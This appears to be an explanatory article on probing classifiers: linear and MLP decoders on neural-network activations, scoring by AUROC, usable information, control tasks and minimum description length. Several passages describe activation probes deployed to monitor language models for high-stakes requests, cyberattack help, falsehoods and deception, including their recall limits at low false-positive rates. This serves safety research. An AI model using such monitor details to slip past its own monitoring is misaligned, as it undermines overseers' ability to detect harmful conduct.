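# Probing Raw and Interpreted Representations in Neural Networks

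## What a probe reads, and two senses of "raw" and "interpreted"

A probe is a small decoder that reads some property from the numbers a neural network computes on the way to its output. The property may be a word's part of speech, the object in a photograph or the truth of a statement. Researchers train probes to learn what information a network holds at a given stage of its processing, and companies also use them to monitor deployed language models because they take little compute. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) dates what may be the first such studies to 2015, when two groups trained classifiers on word embeddings, fixed vectors that each stand for a word. The name came a year later, when Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitted a simple classifier to each layer of an image network and compared these "probes" to thermometers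 that take the temperature in many places at once. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind probes that Google deployed to catch requests for help with cyberattacks.

### Activations and the residual stream

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and computes a new list, called its activation, which it passes on. The activation is a vector, so we can picture it as a point in a space with one dimension per entry. Probing works when inputs that share a property land in one region of this space and other inputs land elsewhere, because a decoder can then learn the boundary between them.

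A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes an activation for each token position at each layer. A 1,000-token prompt in an 80-layer model produces 80,000 activations, each with thousands of coordinates, and the analyst has to choose which activations the probe will read.

Most current language models are transformers, and in a transformer the layers have an unusual relation to one another. Each layer adds to its input instead of replacing it, and for this reason, as *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) explains, people call the running sequence of vectors the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write one layer as two additions. An attention module brings in information from other token positions. Then a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on each position separately, transforms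 what is there:

h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here h is the stream as it enters the layer and h″ is the stream as it leaves. At any depth, the stream equals the token's original embedding plus everything that earlier layers have added at that position. Researchers usually probe the stream because it holds all of this in a single vector.

The individual coordinates of that vector may not mean anything. Barez and colleagues point out that no operation in the residual stream singles out its axes, so a feature can lie along any direction and be spread over thousands of coordinates. A probe therefore has to weigh all the coordinates together.

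### Fitting and testing a probe

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, for example, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) tried to flag conversations that might lead to significant harm. They monitored Llama-3.3-70B, an 80-layer language model from Meta.

They first froze the network's weights. Otherwise the network could learn the property from the probe's training, and the probe would then measure its own influence.

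The next step is to collect labelled examples. McKenzie and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o invent high-stakes and low-stakes situations and then write user messages for each, in varied tones, lengths and languages. In their first attempts, a few words tended to reveal the label. So they used a classifier based only on which words occur to find and remove messages whose label could be predicted from a word like "minor" or "trivial". They also dropped every message that GPT-4o rated between 4 and 7 on a ten-point scale of stakes. This filtering matters because a probe will learn whatever separates the two sets of examples, whether or not it is the property the analyst had in mind.

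The analyst then runs every message through the frozen network and records its activations. The team used cross-validation (training on part of the data and scoring on the rest, in rotation) to choose layer 31. Since each message yields one activation per token, they also needed a way to combine tokens. They tried reading only the last token, averaging over all tokens, taking the highest-scoring token, and several weighted averages. Reading only the last token did consistently badly on this task, probably because the stakes of a conversation depend on all of it.

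The last step is to fit the decoder to the pairs of activations and labels and test it on examples not used in the fitting. McKenzie and colleagues tested theirs on six outside datasets, including medical notes and prompts written to provoke harmful answers.

Belinkov's formal account of probing implies that the score depends on the probe, the dataset of labelled examples, the network, and the data used to train the network. Any of these may cause a low score.

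### Linear and nonlinear decoders

The simplest common decoder is the linear probe. It multiplies each coordinate of the activation h by a learned weight, adds up the products and adds a constant b:

s = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b

In logistic regression, the standard version for yes-or-no properties, the score s becomes a probability through p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ). A score of 0 gives 50% and a score of 2 gives about 88%. Training looks for the weights that minimise the average of log(1 + e⁻ʸˢ), where y is +1 for examples that have the property and −1 for those that lack it. A score of 2 gives a loss of 0.13 if the answer is yes and 2.13 if it is no, so confident mistakes contribute most to the average. The weights define one direction in activation space, and the probe measures how far along that direction an activation lies. Analysts often rescale the coordinates before training so that a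 few large ones do not dominate the rest. Alain and Bengio note that the fitting problem is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally the best.

The usual justification for probing with a single direction is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a network represents a concept as a direction in activation space. Under this hypothesis, an activation's projection onto that direction measures how strongly the concept is present. A linear probe is the right tool for properties represented this way, but it may miss information that the network represents differently.

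The linear representation hypothesis has a strong form, in which all features are linear, and a weak form, in which some are. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, find that most work relies on the weak form, which no single counterexample can refute because it only requires some features to be linear. They propose that every claim of linearity should name the model, the place in the network, the feature and the dataset. An experiment can then test whether a linear map reaches a stated error on that data. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) likewise treats the hypothesis as a family of claims that differ in what counts as the same representation.

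An MLP probe drops the assumption of a single direction. It puts a hidden layer between the activation and the score:

s = v · ReLU(W h + c) + b

Each row of the matrix W is a separate linear detector, c holds one constant per detector, ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and v weights the results. Suppose a property holds whenever one coordinate is far from zero in either direction. No weighted sum can detect this property, because any weight that raises the score at +5 lowers it at −5. Two hidden units can detect it if one responds to positive values, the other responds to negative values, and the output adds their responses.

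This flexibility takes many more parameters. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained both kinds of probe to detect falsehoods, with 256 hidden units in the MLP. One of the models they probed, Qwen3.5-397B, has activations with 4,096 coordinates. On a single layer of that model, the linear probe has 4,097 parameters, made up of 4,096 weights and one constant. The MLP probe has 1,049,089, about 256 times as many, made up of 1,048,576 entries in W, 256 constants, 256 output weights and a final constant.

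The larger probe is often only slightly better. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts (2026)*, a study of how well probes recognise true medical statements, an MLP probe with 128 hidden units improved on logistic regression by an average of 0.037 on the 0-to-1 AUROC scale explained below. The two probes' confidence intervals overlapped in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and writing style. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) notes that larger probes need more examples and may learn the task themselves instead of revealing what the network has learned. They are also less stable. Kramár and colleagues found that probe quality varied a good deal with the random starting weights, especially for nonlinear probes.

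A probe's capacity is separate from its input span, which is the number of layers and token positions it reads at once. Hollinsworth and colleagues scale the two independently. For example, a linear probe can average over a whole conversation and still have low capacity, and an MLP probe with a million parameters may read only one token at one layer.

### How to score a probe

Accuracy is the share of examples a probe classifies correctly. It is misleading when one class is rare. If one message in a hundred is dangerous, a probe that labels every message safe is still 99% accurate.

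AUROC avoids this because it doesn't depend on the cut-off between yes and no. It is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. But a working monitor needs a cut-off, and false alarms usually limit how low it can be set. Recall at a fixed false-positive rate is the share of true cases the probe catches when the cut-off is set so that it flags no more than a chosen share of harmless ones, such as 1%. The two measures can give quite different impressions. The probes of McKenzie and colleagues had an average AUROC comparable to that of medium-sized language models doing the same job, but at a 1% false-positive rate their best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases, against 55% for the best language model. A service with a million harmless messages a day could still get up to 10,000 false alarms a day at that rate.

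An out-of-distribution test uses data of a different kind from the training data. Without one, a good score may mostly reflect the peculiarities of a single dataset. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) trained and tested deception probes on separate parts of the same dataset, and AUROC reached at least 0.993 on nine of ten datasets. The paper treats these figures as an upper bound rather than a forecast of performance on other data. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts failed to generalize to long ones. They also set their thresholds on a validation set that differs in kind from the test data, so that tuning on similar data would not inflate the final score.

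### Two kinds of processing

A representation can contain information that is hard to extract. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion, shown as a picture and as a hex dump, which prints the file's bytes as rows of digits and letters. The hex dump contains more information, but a person can quickly recognize the lion only in the picture.

A network similarly transforms pixels or token embeddings, layer by layer, into forms that suit its task. In Alain and Bengio's image networks, linear classifiers performed better on deeper layers. In this first sense, a representation is raw near the input and becomes more interpreted with depth.

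In the second sense, the interpretation happens outside the network. Raw activations are the vectors exactly as the network produced them. They become interpreted representations when an analyst passes them through a tool before the final reading. The tool may be a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which rewrites an activation as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary, or a text reader, which is a language model trained to describe activations or answer questions about them in words.

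A representation can be raw in one sense and interpreted in the other. An activation from layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B has already gone through a lot of processing in the network, but it is still raw in the sense that no analysis tool has been applied to it. The SAE latents of a first-layer activation (the strengths of its dictionary entries) are an analyst's interpretation of something the network has barely begun to process. Calling a probe's input "raw" without specifying the sense leaves it unclear how much work the probe still has to do.

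The work of making a property explicit can fall mostly on the probe or mostly on the network. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) gives an extreme case, in which a language model is trained to write captions from the output of a frozen image encoder. The language model is formally a probe, since it is a decoder on top of frozen activations. But the image network never learned to produce text, so the captioning skill belongs to the decoder. With a linear probe on a well-chosen layer, the network does nearly all the work. This raises the question of whether the network, the probe or the analyst's tool makes a property explicit, and how much evidence, data and computation each choice requires.

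Leaving the interpretation to the network takes the least compute, because the activations already exist and a linear probe adds only a few thousand multiplications per reading. McKenzie and colleagues report that this uses six orders of magnitude less compute than language-model monitors. A linear probe's success is also comparatively easy to interpret, because a weighted sum can do little computation of its own. *The Knowing-Saying Gap (2026)*, a study of how models register errors, gives this as its reason for using linear probes. The drawback is that the analyst is limited to the representations the network already has. If a linear probe fails, the property may be absent or present in another form.

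A larger probe can recover some of those other forms, but it needs more labelled data and provides weaker evidence. Barez and colleagues explain that high accuracy may mean either that the network encodes the property in a complicated way or that the probe computes the property from other features in the activation.

An SAE trains without labels, but someone must then work out what its latents represent. Davies and Khakzar observe that this work must be repeated for every new model, layer or autoencoder, whereas the same labelled probing dataset can be used for all of them. A text reader answers in plain words but needs a language model to do so. Barez and colleagues warn that it may reconstruct the original prompt from the activation and infer the answer from that prompt.

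## Why processing makes information easier to read without adding any

Each layer of a network works only with what earlier layers pass to it, so it cannot add information about the input. Linear probes can still do better on deeper layers, as Alain and Bengio found, because a probe's score depends on the form of the information as well as its amount.

### The data processing inequality

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. The entropy H(Y) of a label Y is the uncertainty about it before anyone has seen any data. For a yes-or-no label with equal odds, it is 1 bit. The conditional entropy H(Y|X) is the average uncertainty that remains for someone who has seen X. The mutual information between X and Y is the difference:

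I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

Now suppose a network computes an activation h from an input X. By the data processing inequality, h carries no more information about any label than X does:

I(h; Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

Anyone who has the input X can compute the representation h, and can then do whatever a person with only h could do. The same holds between any layer and the next. So an unlimited decoder, one that can learn any function and has all the training data it needs, does at least as well on the raw pixels or text as on any later layer.

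In a language model, the inequality applies to a whole layer, not to each token position separately. Attention can add information about the surrounding text to the activation at one position as depth increases, but that activation still cannot contain more information than the text the model has read.

The inequality also puts a ceiling on probe scores, and that ceiling falls when the data is less informative. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trained small transformers to combine the results of several studies into one estimate, then probed them for the studies' total precision. On a new kind of data, the probe's R² (the share of variance it explained) fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the best score possible from the full input also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47. One simple part of the input gave 0.01 by itself on the old data and 0.09 on the new. Between that floor and the ceiling, the probe recovered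 (0.64 − 0.01) / (0.82 − 0.01) = 78% of the range on the old data and 82% on the new, so the network was extracting about as large a share as before.

Layers can also lose information. Image networks discard a lot of detail, but language models appear to lose almost nothing. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in a standard text-generating transformer, different prompts produce different activations at the last token with probability one. The proof treats the distance between two prompts' activations as a function of the network's weights, which is so smooth that it must be zero either everywhere or only on a set of weights with no volume. For any two different prompts, some weights produce different activations, so the distance cannot be zero everywhere. Random starting weights therefore have probability zero of causing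 a collision, where both prompts produce the same activations, and gradient descent does not move the weights to where one occurs. The guarantee can fail for networks that round their numbers or use non-smooth functions such as ReLU, but the team found no collisions in billions of comparisons on six language models.

They also built an algorithm that recovers the exact prompt from one layer's activations at all positions. It runs the model on candidates for the first token, keeps the one whose activation matches, and moves on to the next token. The answer is unique, and as *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) notes, the difficulty is computing it efficiently. This decoder contains the whole language model. If we allow such decoders, any property that the prompt determines can be decoded from every layer, so finding it in a layer reveals nothing about that layer.

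### Decoding from the retina

Neuroscientists encountered this problem before machine-learning researchers did. *Probing Artificial Neural Networks* (Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky, 2021) reports that neuroscientists call it "decoding from the retina". Everything we can recognise by sight must be decodable from the retina, but that does not mean the retina recognises objects.

DiCarlo and Cox (2007), in *Untangling invariant object recognition*, use geometry to explain the difficulty. About a million cells carry signals out of each retina, so an image is a point in a space with about a million dimensions. As a face turns, moves or changes size, its point moves along a curved surface. The surfaces for two different faces lie crumpled together like two sheets of paper. They don't cross, so the information that tells the faces apart is there, but no flat boundary can separate them. Later visual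 areas flatten the surfaces and pull them apart until a flat boundary can separate them.

DiCarlo and Cox acknowledge that we could also describe recognition as one very complicated decoder applied to the retina. They prefer to describe it as a series of new representations followed by a simple decoder, because this matches the anatomy and a single neuron can act as the simple decoder by comparing a weighted sum with a threshold. In *How does the brain solve visual object recognition?*, DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust (2012) accordingly call information "explicit" when a weighted sum can read it. On this definition, the visual system makes object identity explicit without creating any information about it.

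The choice of decoder therefore changes what a positive result means. *What Makes a Pattern?*, a review of decoding methods for brain scans, points out that a nonlinear classifier might read faces from early visual cortex even though the neurons there do not code for faces explicitly. *Interpreting encoding and decoding models* (Kriegeskorte and Douglas, 2018) states that a linear decoder's success indicates that a downstream neuron with enough of the right inputs could read the same information.

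Kriegeskorte and Douglas note that a linear decoder could tell one photograph of a cat from one photograph of a dog using retinal responses alone, since any two images differ somewhere. The decoder shows that a region separates cats from dogs only if it also works on animals it was not trained on. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, add that linear classifiers will use almost any difference between conditions. In brain scans, they read the direction of motion better from the primary visual cortex than from an area that specialises in motion. Information is therefore "explicit" if a downstream neuron could read it, whether or not one does.

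### Alain and Bengio's measurements

Alain and Bengio applied the same approach to artificial networks. They started with a small network that classifies handwritten digits, with two convolutional layers and two fully connected ones, and put a linear probe before and after every operation. In the trained network, the probes' error fell at almost every step. But error also fell in the untrained network, from 8% at the input to 2% after several layers of random weights, with the largest drop at the first ReLU. Since the untrained network had learned nothing about digits, lower probe error at a deeper layer is not by itself evidence of learning.

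They then probed ResNet-50, a trained network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. A linear probe on the input was wrong 99% of the time. The table gives the error after each of the network's 16 blocks, grouped by the number of channels (separate feature maps) in the activation.

| Blocks | Channels | Probe error, first block to last |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 256 | 94% to 88% |
| 4–7 | 512 | 87% to 76% |
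| 8–13 | 1,024 | 77% to 51% |
| 14–16 | 2,048 | 41% to 31% |

The comparison is not entirely even, because Alain and Bengio kept the probes small by reducing each channel to a single number. Later blocks have more channels, so their probes had more coordinates, while the probe on the input image had only three, one per colour. Extra coordinates cannot explain the whole trend, though, because error also fell within every group of blocks, where the number of channels is constant. The first two doublings of the channels also made almost no difference.

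Their third network, Inception v3, has millions of coordinates in its early layers. They gave each probe 1,000 randomly chosen coordinates, and error again fell almost steadily with depth.

Alain and Bengio concluded that linear separability increases with depth, even though training requires it only at the last layer. However, their probes predicted the same categories that the networks had learned to output, and other properties need not become more separable with depth. For example, *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) found that information for a retrieval task was easiest to read linearly in the middle layers of small language models.

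### Usable information

The theory that fits these results came in 2020. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replaced the unlimited decoder with a stated family V of permitted decoders. Each decoder f in the family takes an input x and gives a probability f[x](y) to every possible label y. The uncertainty that remains is the average log loss of the best decoder in the family:

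H_V(Y|X) = the lowest average of −log₂ f[x](y) over all f in V

H_V(Y|∅) is the same quantity for decoders that receive no input and can only learn how common each label is. Usable information, or V-information, is the improvement that the input brings:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X)

We can estimate usable information from a probe's test loss. Suppose a yes-or-no property is evenly balanced, so guessing gives a loss of 1 bit per example. A logistic-regression probe has an average loss of 0.21, measured in natural logarithms. Dividing by 0.693 converts this to 0.30 bits, so the probe has extracted about 0.70 bits of usable information per example.

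If the family V contains every possible decoder, usable information equals mutual information. For linear regression under standard assumptions, it equals R² multiplied by the variance of the target. V must include decoders that ignore their input, which guarantees that usable information is never negative. Mutual information is hard to estimate for vectors with many coordinates, but Xu and colleagues could bound the error in estimating usable information when V has limited complexity. Typically, four times as many examples halve the bound.

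Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase with processing. Xu and colleagues give the example of encrypted messages. Anyone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, so the encrypted and plain texts carry the same mutual information about each message's topic. An ordinary text classifier extracts almost nothing from the encrypted version but a lot from the plain one, so decryption increases the usable information for that classifier.

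Xu and colleagues call this a violation of the data processing inequality, whereas *Data Checklist* (2024) says there is no violation because processing only makes existing information more usable. Both agree that processing can increase usable information. The inequality is a theorem about mutual information, and usable information is a different quantity that need not obey it.

Processing can make information easier to read only if it does something the permitted decoders cannot. A linear layer followed by a linear probe is a linear function of the layer's input, so a linear probe could have computed it without the layer. A purely linear step therefore never increases the information that linear probes can use, given enough data to fit them. This agrees with Alain and Bengio's untrained network, where the largest improvement came at the first nonlinear step.

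### A worked example

Let a and b be two independent coordinates, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let the property be their product, y = ab. The property is +1 when the signs agree and −1 when they differ. Since a and b together determine y, they carry 1 bit of mutual information about it.

A logistic-regression probe on (a, b) computes the score s = w₁a + w₂b + c, and its loss on each example is log₂(1 + e⁻ʸˢ). To find the lowest possible loss, take the average of ys over the four equally likely cases. Because a² and b² are always 1,

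average of ys = w₁ × average of b + w₂ × average of a + c × average of ab = 0

The loss is a convex function of ys, and the average of a convex function is never lower than its value at the average. The average loss is therefore at least log₂(1 + e⁰) = 1 bit, whatever the weights. Setting every weight to zero achieves this minimum, because the model then assigns each label a probability of 50%. A decoder with no input also has a loss of 1 bit, so logistic regression extracts 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

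A linear rule can still get most of the answers right. Take s = a + b − 1 and predict the sign of s:

| a | b | y | s | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | right |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | right |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | right |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | −3 | wrong |

This is 75% accuracy, and no linear rule can do better. A rule that got all four cases right would make ys positive in each, so its average could not be zero.

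The rule's accuracy does not help logistic regression. Its log loss is 0.45 bits for each right answer and 4.40 for the wrong one, an average of 1.44 bits, which is worse than guessing. A decoder that applies a linear threshold and then reports how often each answer occurs on each side extracts 0.31 bits from the same two coordinates, because y is always +1 on the positive side and is −1 two times out of three on the negative side. So a figure for usable information means little unless we also name the family of decoders, and "linear" is not always specific enough.

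Adding one product term makes the probe a simple polynomial probe that extracts the full bit. With s = w₃ab, ys equals w₃ in all four cases, so the loss is log₂(1 + e⁻ʷ³), which is about 0.01 bits at w₃ = 5 and approaches zero as w₃ grows.

The network could do this multiplication instead of the probe. For these values, ab = ReLU(a + b) + ReLU(−a − b) − 1, so a layer with two hidden units can compute the product and pass on (a, b, ab). A linear probe can then read y from the third coordinate and extract the full bit. The layer adds no mutual information with y, since a and b already determined ab.

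Now suppose the layer has room for only two coordinates and passes on (a, ab). The property y is still easy to read, but b is not. No information is lost, since b = a × ab, but recovering b again takes a product. Because a and ab are independent and evenly balanced, the calculation above applies with b in place of y, and logistic regression extracts 0 bits about b.

| What the probe reads | Bits about a | Bits about b | Bits about y = ab |
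|---|---|---|---|
| (a, b) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (a, b, ab) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (a, ab) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Every entry in this table would be 1 for an unlimited decoder, but for logistic regression, replacing b with ab makes one property readable and hides another. Something similar may happen in language models. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) found that word identity was hardest to read linearly around the middle layers. For the same reason, *Where meaning lives* (2026) warns against concluding that the final layers of language models have lost psycholinguistic features just because linear probes rarely recovered them best there.

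### Should the probe be as strong as possible?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued against the preference for simple probes. If the purpose of probing is to find out how much information a representation R holds about a property T, then the quantity to estimate is the mutual information I(T; R). A probe with average log loss L shows that

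I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − L

A probe with a lower loss gives a tighter bound, so researchers should use the best probe they can train, however complex. Others had worried that a strong probe might learn the task itself, and proposed control tasks with arbitrary labels to detect this. Pimentel and colleagues replied that, for mutual information, learning the task is the same as finding the information in the representation.

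They prove that their argument has an awkward consequence. If BERT, an early transformer language model, produces different activations for every sentence, then those activations hold exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. A perfect probe would therefore measure a fact about language and nothing specific to BERT.

Pimentel and colleagues trained 50 MLP probes for each measurement and kept the best. They compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word a fixed vector regardless of context. In English, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 3.61 bits. The fastText vector reduced it to 0.39 bits and BERT's activation to 0.23. But BERT left less uncertainty than fastText in only five of eleven languages. In Basque, BERT left 0.36 bits and fastText only 0.29, which should be impossible, because BERT's activation determines the word and therefore also its fastText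 vector. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to limited training data. Their estimates reflect what an MLP could learn to extract from the available examples, which is closer to usable information than to mutual information. They concede that earlier studies may have aimed to measure "ease of extraction" and recommend that future work define it rigorously, citing the theory of Xu and colleagues as a possible attempt.

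Most researchers who use probes want to know how easily information can be extracted. When they ask at which layer a network works out the subject of a sentence, they already know that the sentence contains the answer. They want to find where the network has made it accessible. An unlimited decoder can't show this, because it would give the same result at every layer that preserves the input. Ivanova and colleagues therefore choose the probe's capacity according to the research goal. The probe needs no limit if the goal is only to predict a property from activations, but if the goal is to learn whether later parts of the network could easily use the property, the probe should resemble those parts in what it can compute.

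That second goal does not automatically favour a linear probe. Ivanova and colleagues point out that most steps from one layer to the next are nonlinear, so a network may be able to use information that a linear probe misses. They say researchers should justify any limit they place on a probe.

Comparisons between representations also need equally capable decoders. *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* (2026) describes a model that generates human movement in steps, estimating the final motion at each one. A linear probe on the model's last layer predicted how well balanced the final motion would be, and was more accurate than a balance score calculated from the model's estimate. This does not show that the model has hidden knowledge of balance, because the model computes its estimate from that same layer. The activations therefore hold at least as much information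 as the estimate, and a trained probe has an advantage over a fixed formula. To support a claim of hidden knowledge, the probe on the layer would have to beat an equally flexible probe on the estimate, or add information to it.

*Conditional probing* (2021) measures how much usable information a layer adds to a baseline representation. Researchers train one probe on the baseline joined to the layer's activation and another on the baseline joined to zeros. The difference in their performance is the usable information the layer adds. If the baseline is the word's own embedding, this difference shows how much information the network has made easier to read by processing context.

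## Telling what the representation holds from what the probe learned

Most words nearly always have the same part of speech. A probe can therefore label parts of speech well by identifying each word from its activation and assigning the tag it had in the training data, even if the network does nothing with grammar. A probe with more capacity can store more of these associations, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about the network. The remedies below all compare the probe's score with a baseline, such as its score on arbitrary labels, on an untrained network or on the text alone.

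### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can memorise by giving it a task that requires memorising. They probed ELMo, a 2018 recurrent language model with one layer of context-free word vectors and two layers that use context. The real task was to assign each word in a hand-labelled corpus one of 45 part-of-speech tags.

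For the control task, they drew a random tag for each distinct word form, with the same tag frequencies as in the real data. Every occurrence of that word then keeps its random tag, whatever the sentence. If "run" happens to draw the preposition tag, it is a preposition throughout the training and test data. A probe can get these tags right only by identifying the word and remembering its tag. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

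selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

These were the results on ELMo's first contextual layer:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

A probe's high accuracy is weak evidence about the representation if its selectivity is low. The large MLP could learn arbitrary tags almost as well as real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy does little to show that ELMo represents parts of speech. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points and nearly quadrupled selectivity. Training on fewer sentences also raised selectivity, because a general rule takes fewer examples to learn than the tags of thousands of separate words. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and was then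 the most popular way to constrain probes, lowered the large MLP's selectivity to 4.1. Even the linear probe memorised a lot, reaching 71% accuracy on random tags.

Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. The linear probe was 0.6 points more accurate on ELMo's first contextual layer than on its second, but 5.4 points more selective on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer and that this may explain its slightly higher accuracy.

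The same result reveals a weakness in control tasks, because accuracy on them depends on the representation as well as the probe. The linear probe scored 71.2% on random tags at the first layer and 65.2% at the second. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found the same problem with a method that replaces the classifier with a prompt to the language model. Prompting reached 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones, although other tests in the paper had indicated that it learned little of the task by itself. The paper questions the assumption that random labels measure only the probe, since the representation may supply what the control task needs.

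Pimentel and colleagues, who argued for the strongest possible probe, object that the control task is too unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it has only one tag. The ideal solution to that task is a lookup table that guesses the most common tag for unfamiliar words. They also ask why a probe should be penalised for memorising, when learning words is a large part of learning a language. At most, low selectivity shows that a probe could have memorised the real task, not that it did.

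A control task can also resemble the real task too closely. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, probed 25 language models for a word's inflection (such as past tense) and its lexeme (the base word, such as "walk" for "walked"). They assigned random labels to word forms, as Hewitt and Liang had. Selectivity was about 0.4 to 0.6 for inflection but near zero for lexemes. They take the low lexeme selectivity as a sign that surface correlations drive the high lexeme accuracy in early layers. But a word form usually determines its lexeme, so a lookup table could nearly solve the real task too, and selectivity would probably have been low whatever the models represented.

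### Untrained networks and the text alone

A control task changes the labels but keeps the activations. Researchers can also change the activations, for instance by giving the network random weights, and fit a new probe to the original labels. If the new probe does as well as the original, the network's training cannot explain the original score.

Hewitt and Liang trained a linear probe on an untrained recurrent layer placed on top of ELMo's trained word vectors. The probe tagged 96.3% of words correctly, compared with 96.6% for a probe on ELMo's second contextual layer. By this measure, training had added almost nothing to that layer. Random layers can do this well because they preserve word identity and mix in information from neighbouring words. Alain and Bengio's untrained digit network likewise made digits easier to classify.

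However, equal probe accuracy on a trained and an untrained network does not prove that the trained one lacks the property, because the two probes may rely on different information. The linear probe's selectivity was 31.4 on the trained layer and 20.6 on the untrained one, so it probably relied more on word identity there. Hewitt and Liang also cite earlier work by Zhang and Bowman in which the trained network clearly outperformed the untrained one when the probe had fewer training examples. The networks also differ on harder tasks. When the probe had to find the word on which each word depends grammatically, it scored 79.9% on the untrained layer and 89.7% on ELMo's first contextual layer.

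A text-only baseline predicts the labels without the network's contextual layers, or without the network altogether. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020), in *Pareto Probing*, built a dictionary from the training labels and looked up each test word in it. This gave the right part of speech for 86% of English words and 72% of Marathi ones. For dependency labels, which name the grammatical relation between two words, the dictionary's accuracy in English was lower, at 68%. If a probe on a large network scores 88% on English parts of speech, it therefore beats the dictionary by only two points.

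Context-free word vectors make a stronger baseline. Pimentel and colleagues found that fastText vectors reduced the uncertainty about English dependency labels from 4.48 bits to 1.00, and BERT's activations reduced it to 0.45. The difference of 0.55 bits is 12% of the initial uncertainty, the largest share among the eleven languages they tested.

A text-only baseline can be too strong for testing what a network has made easy to read. By the data processing inequality, a powerful enough text classifier can match any probe, so a probe's failure to beat one is not evidence either way. A fair test needs a baseline about as simple as the probe. A company choosing a monitor, however, should compare the probe with the best text classifier it can afford, because it could deploy either one.

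### Minimum description length

A probe's accuracy after full training does not show how much effort it took to reach that accuracy. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure this effort by treating probing as a communication problem. Alice has the activations and their labels, and Bob has only the activations. The description length is the number of bits Alice must send for Bob to recover every label. She needs to send fewer bits when the labels are easy to predict from the activations.

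Bob does not have a trained probe, so the cost of learning one must be part of the total. Voita and Titov's online code includes it as follows:

1. Alice and Bob agree on a probe architecture, its random starting weights and a training procedure.
2. Alice sends the first t₁ labels without a model. With K possible labels, each costs log₂ K bits.
3. Both train the same probe on those labels, and Alice uses its predictions to encode the next block. A label to which the probe gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits.
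4. Both retrain on all the labels sent so far, and the process repeats until Bob has them all.

If the blocks end at labels t₁, t₂, … t_S, the total length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁ | their activations)

where the sum runs from i = 1 to S − 1 and pᵢ is the probe trained on the first tᵢ labels. In practice, nobody sends anything. The researcher trains ten probes, on 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4% and so on up to 50% of the data, and adds up their losses on the blocks that follow.

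In an invented example, two yes-or-no properties have 1,000 labels each. A probe trained on all the data is equally accurate on both, but it learns one from far fewer examples than the other.

| Labels in the block | Trained on | Quickly learned property | Slowly learned property |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | nothing | 100 × 1.00 = 100 bits | 100 × 1.00 = 100 bits |
| 101–200 | 100 labels | 100 × 0.50 = 50 bits | 100 × 0.95 = 95 bits |
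| 201–400 | 200 labels | 200 × 0.30 = 60 bits | 200 × 0.80 = 160 bits |
| 401–1,000 | 400 labels | 600 × 0.20 = 120 bits | 600 × 0.50 = 300 bits |
| Total | | 330 bits | 655 bits |

The final accuracies would be the same, but the slowly learned property would take about twice as many bits to encode. A code that is long compared with the code for a control task or an untrained network is evidence against the claim that the representation makes the property easy to read.

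Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment with a large MLP probe. Each cell gives the result for real tags, then for random tags.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy | Online code, in thousands of bits |
|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 93.7% / 96.3% | 173 / 302 |
| First contextual | 97.5% / 91.9% | 96 / 515 |
| Second contextual | 97.3% / 89.4% | 115 / 717 |

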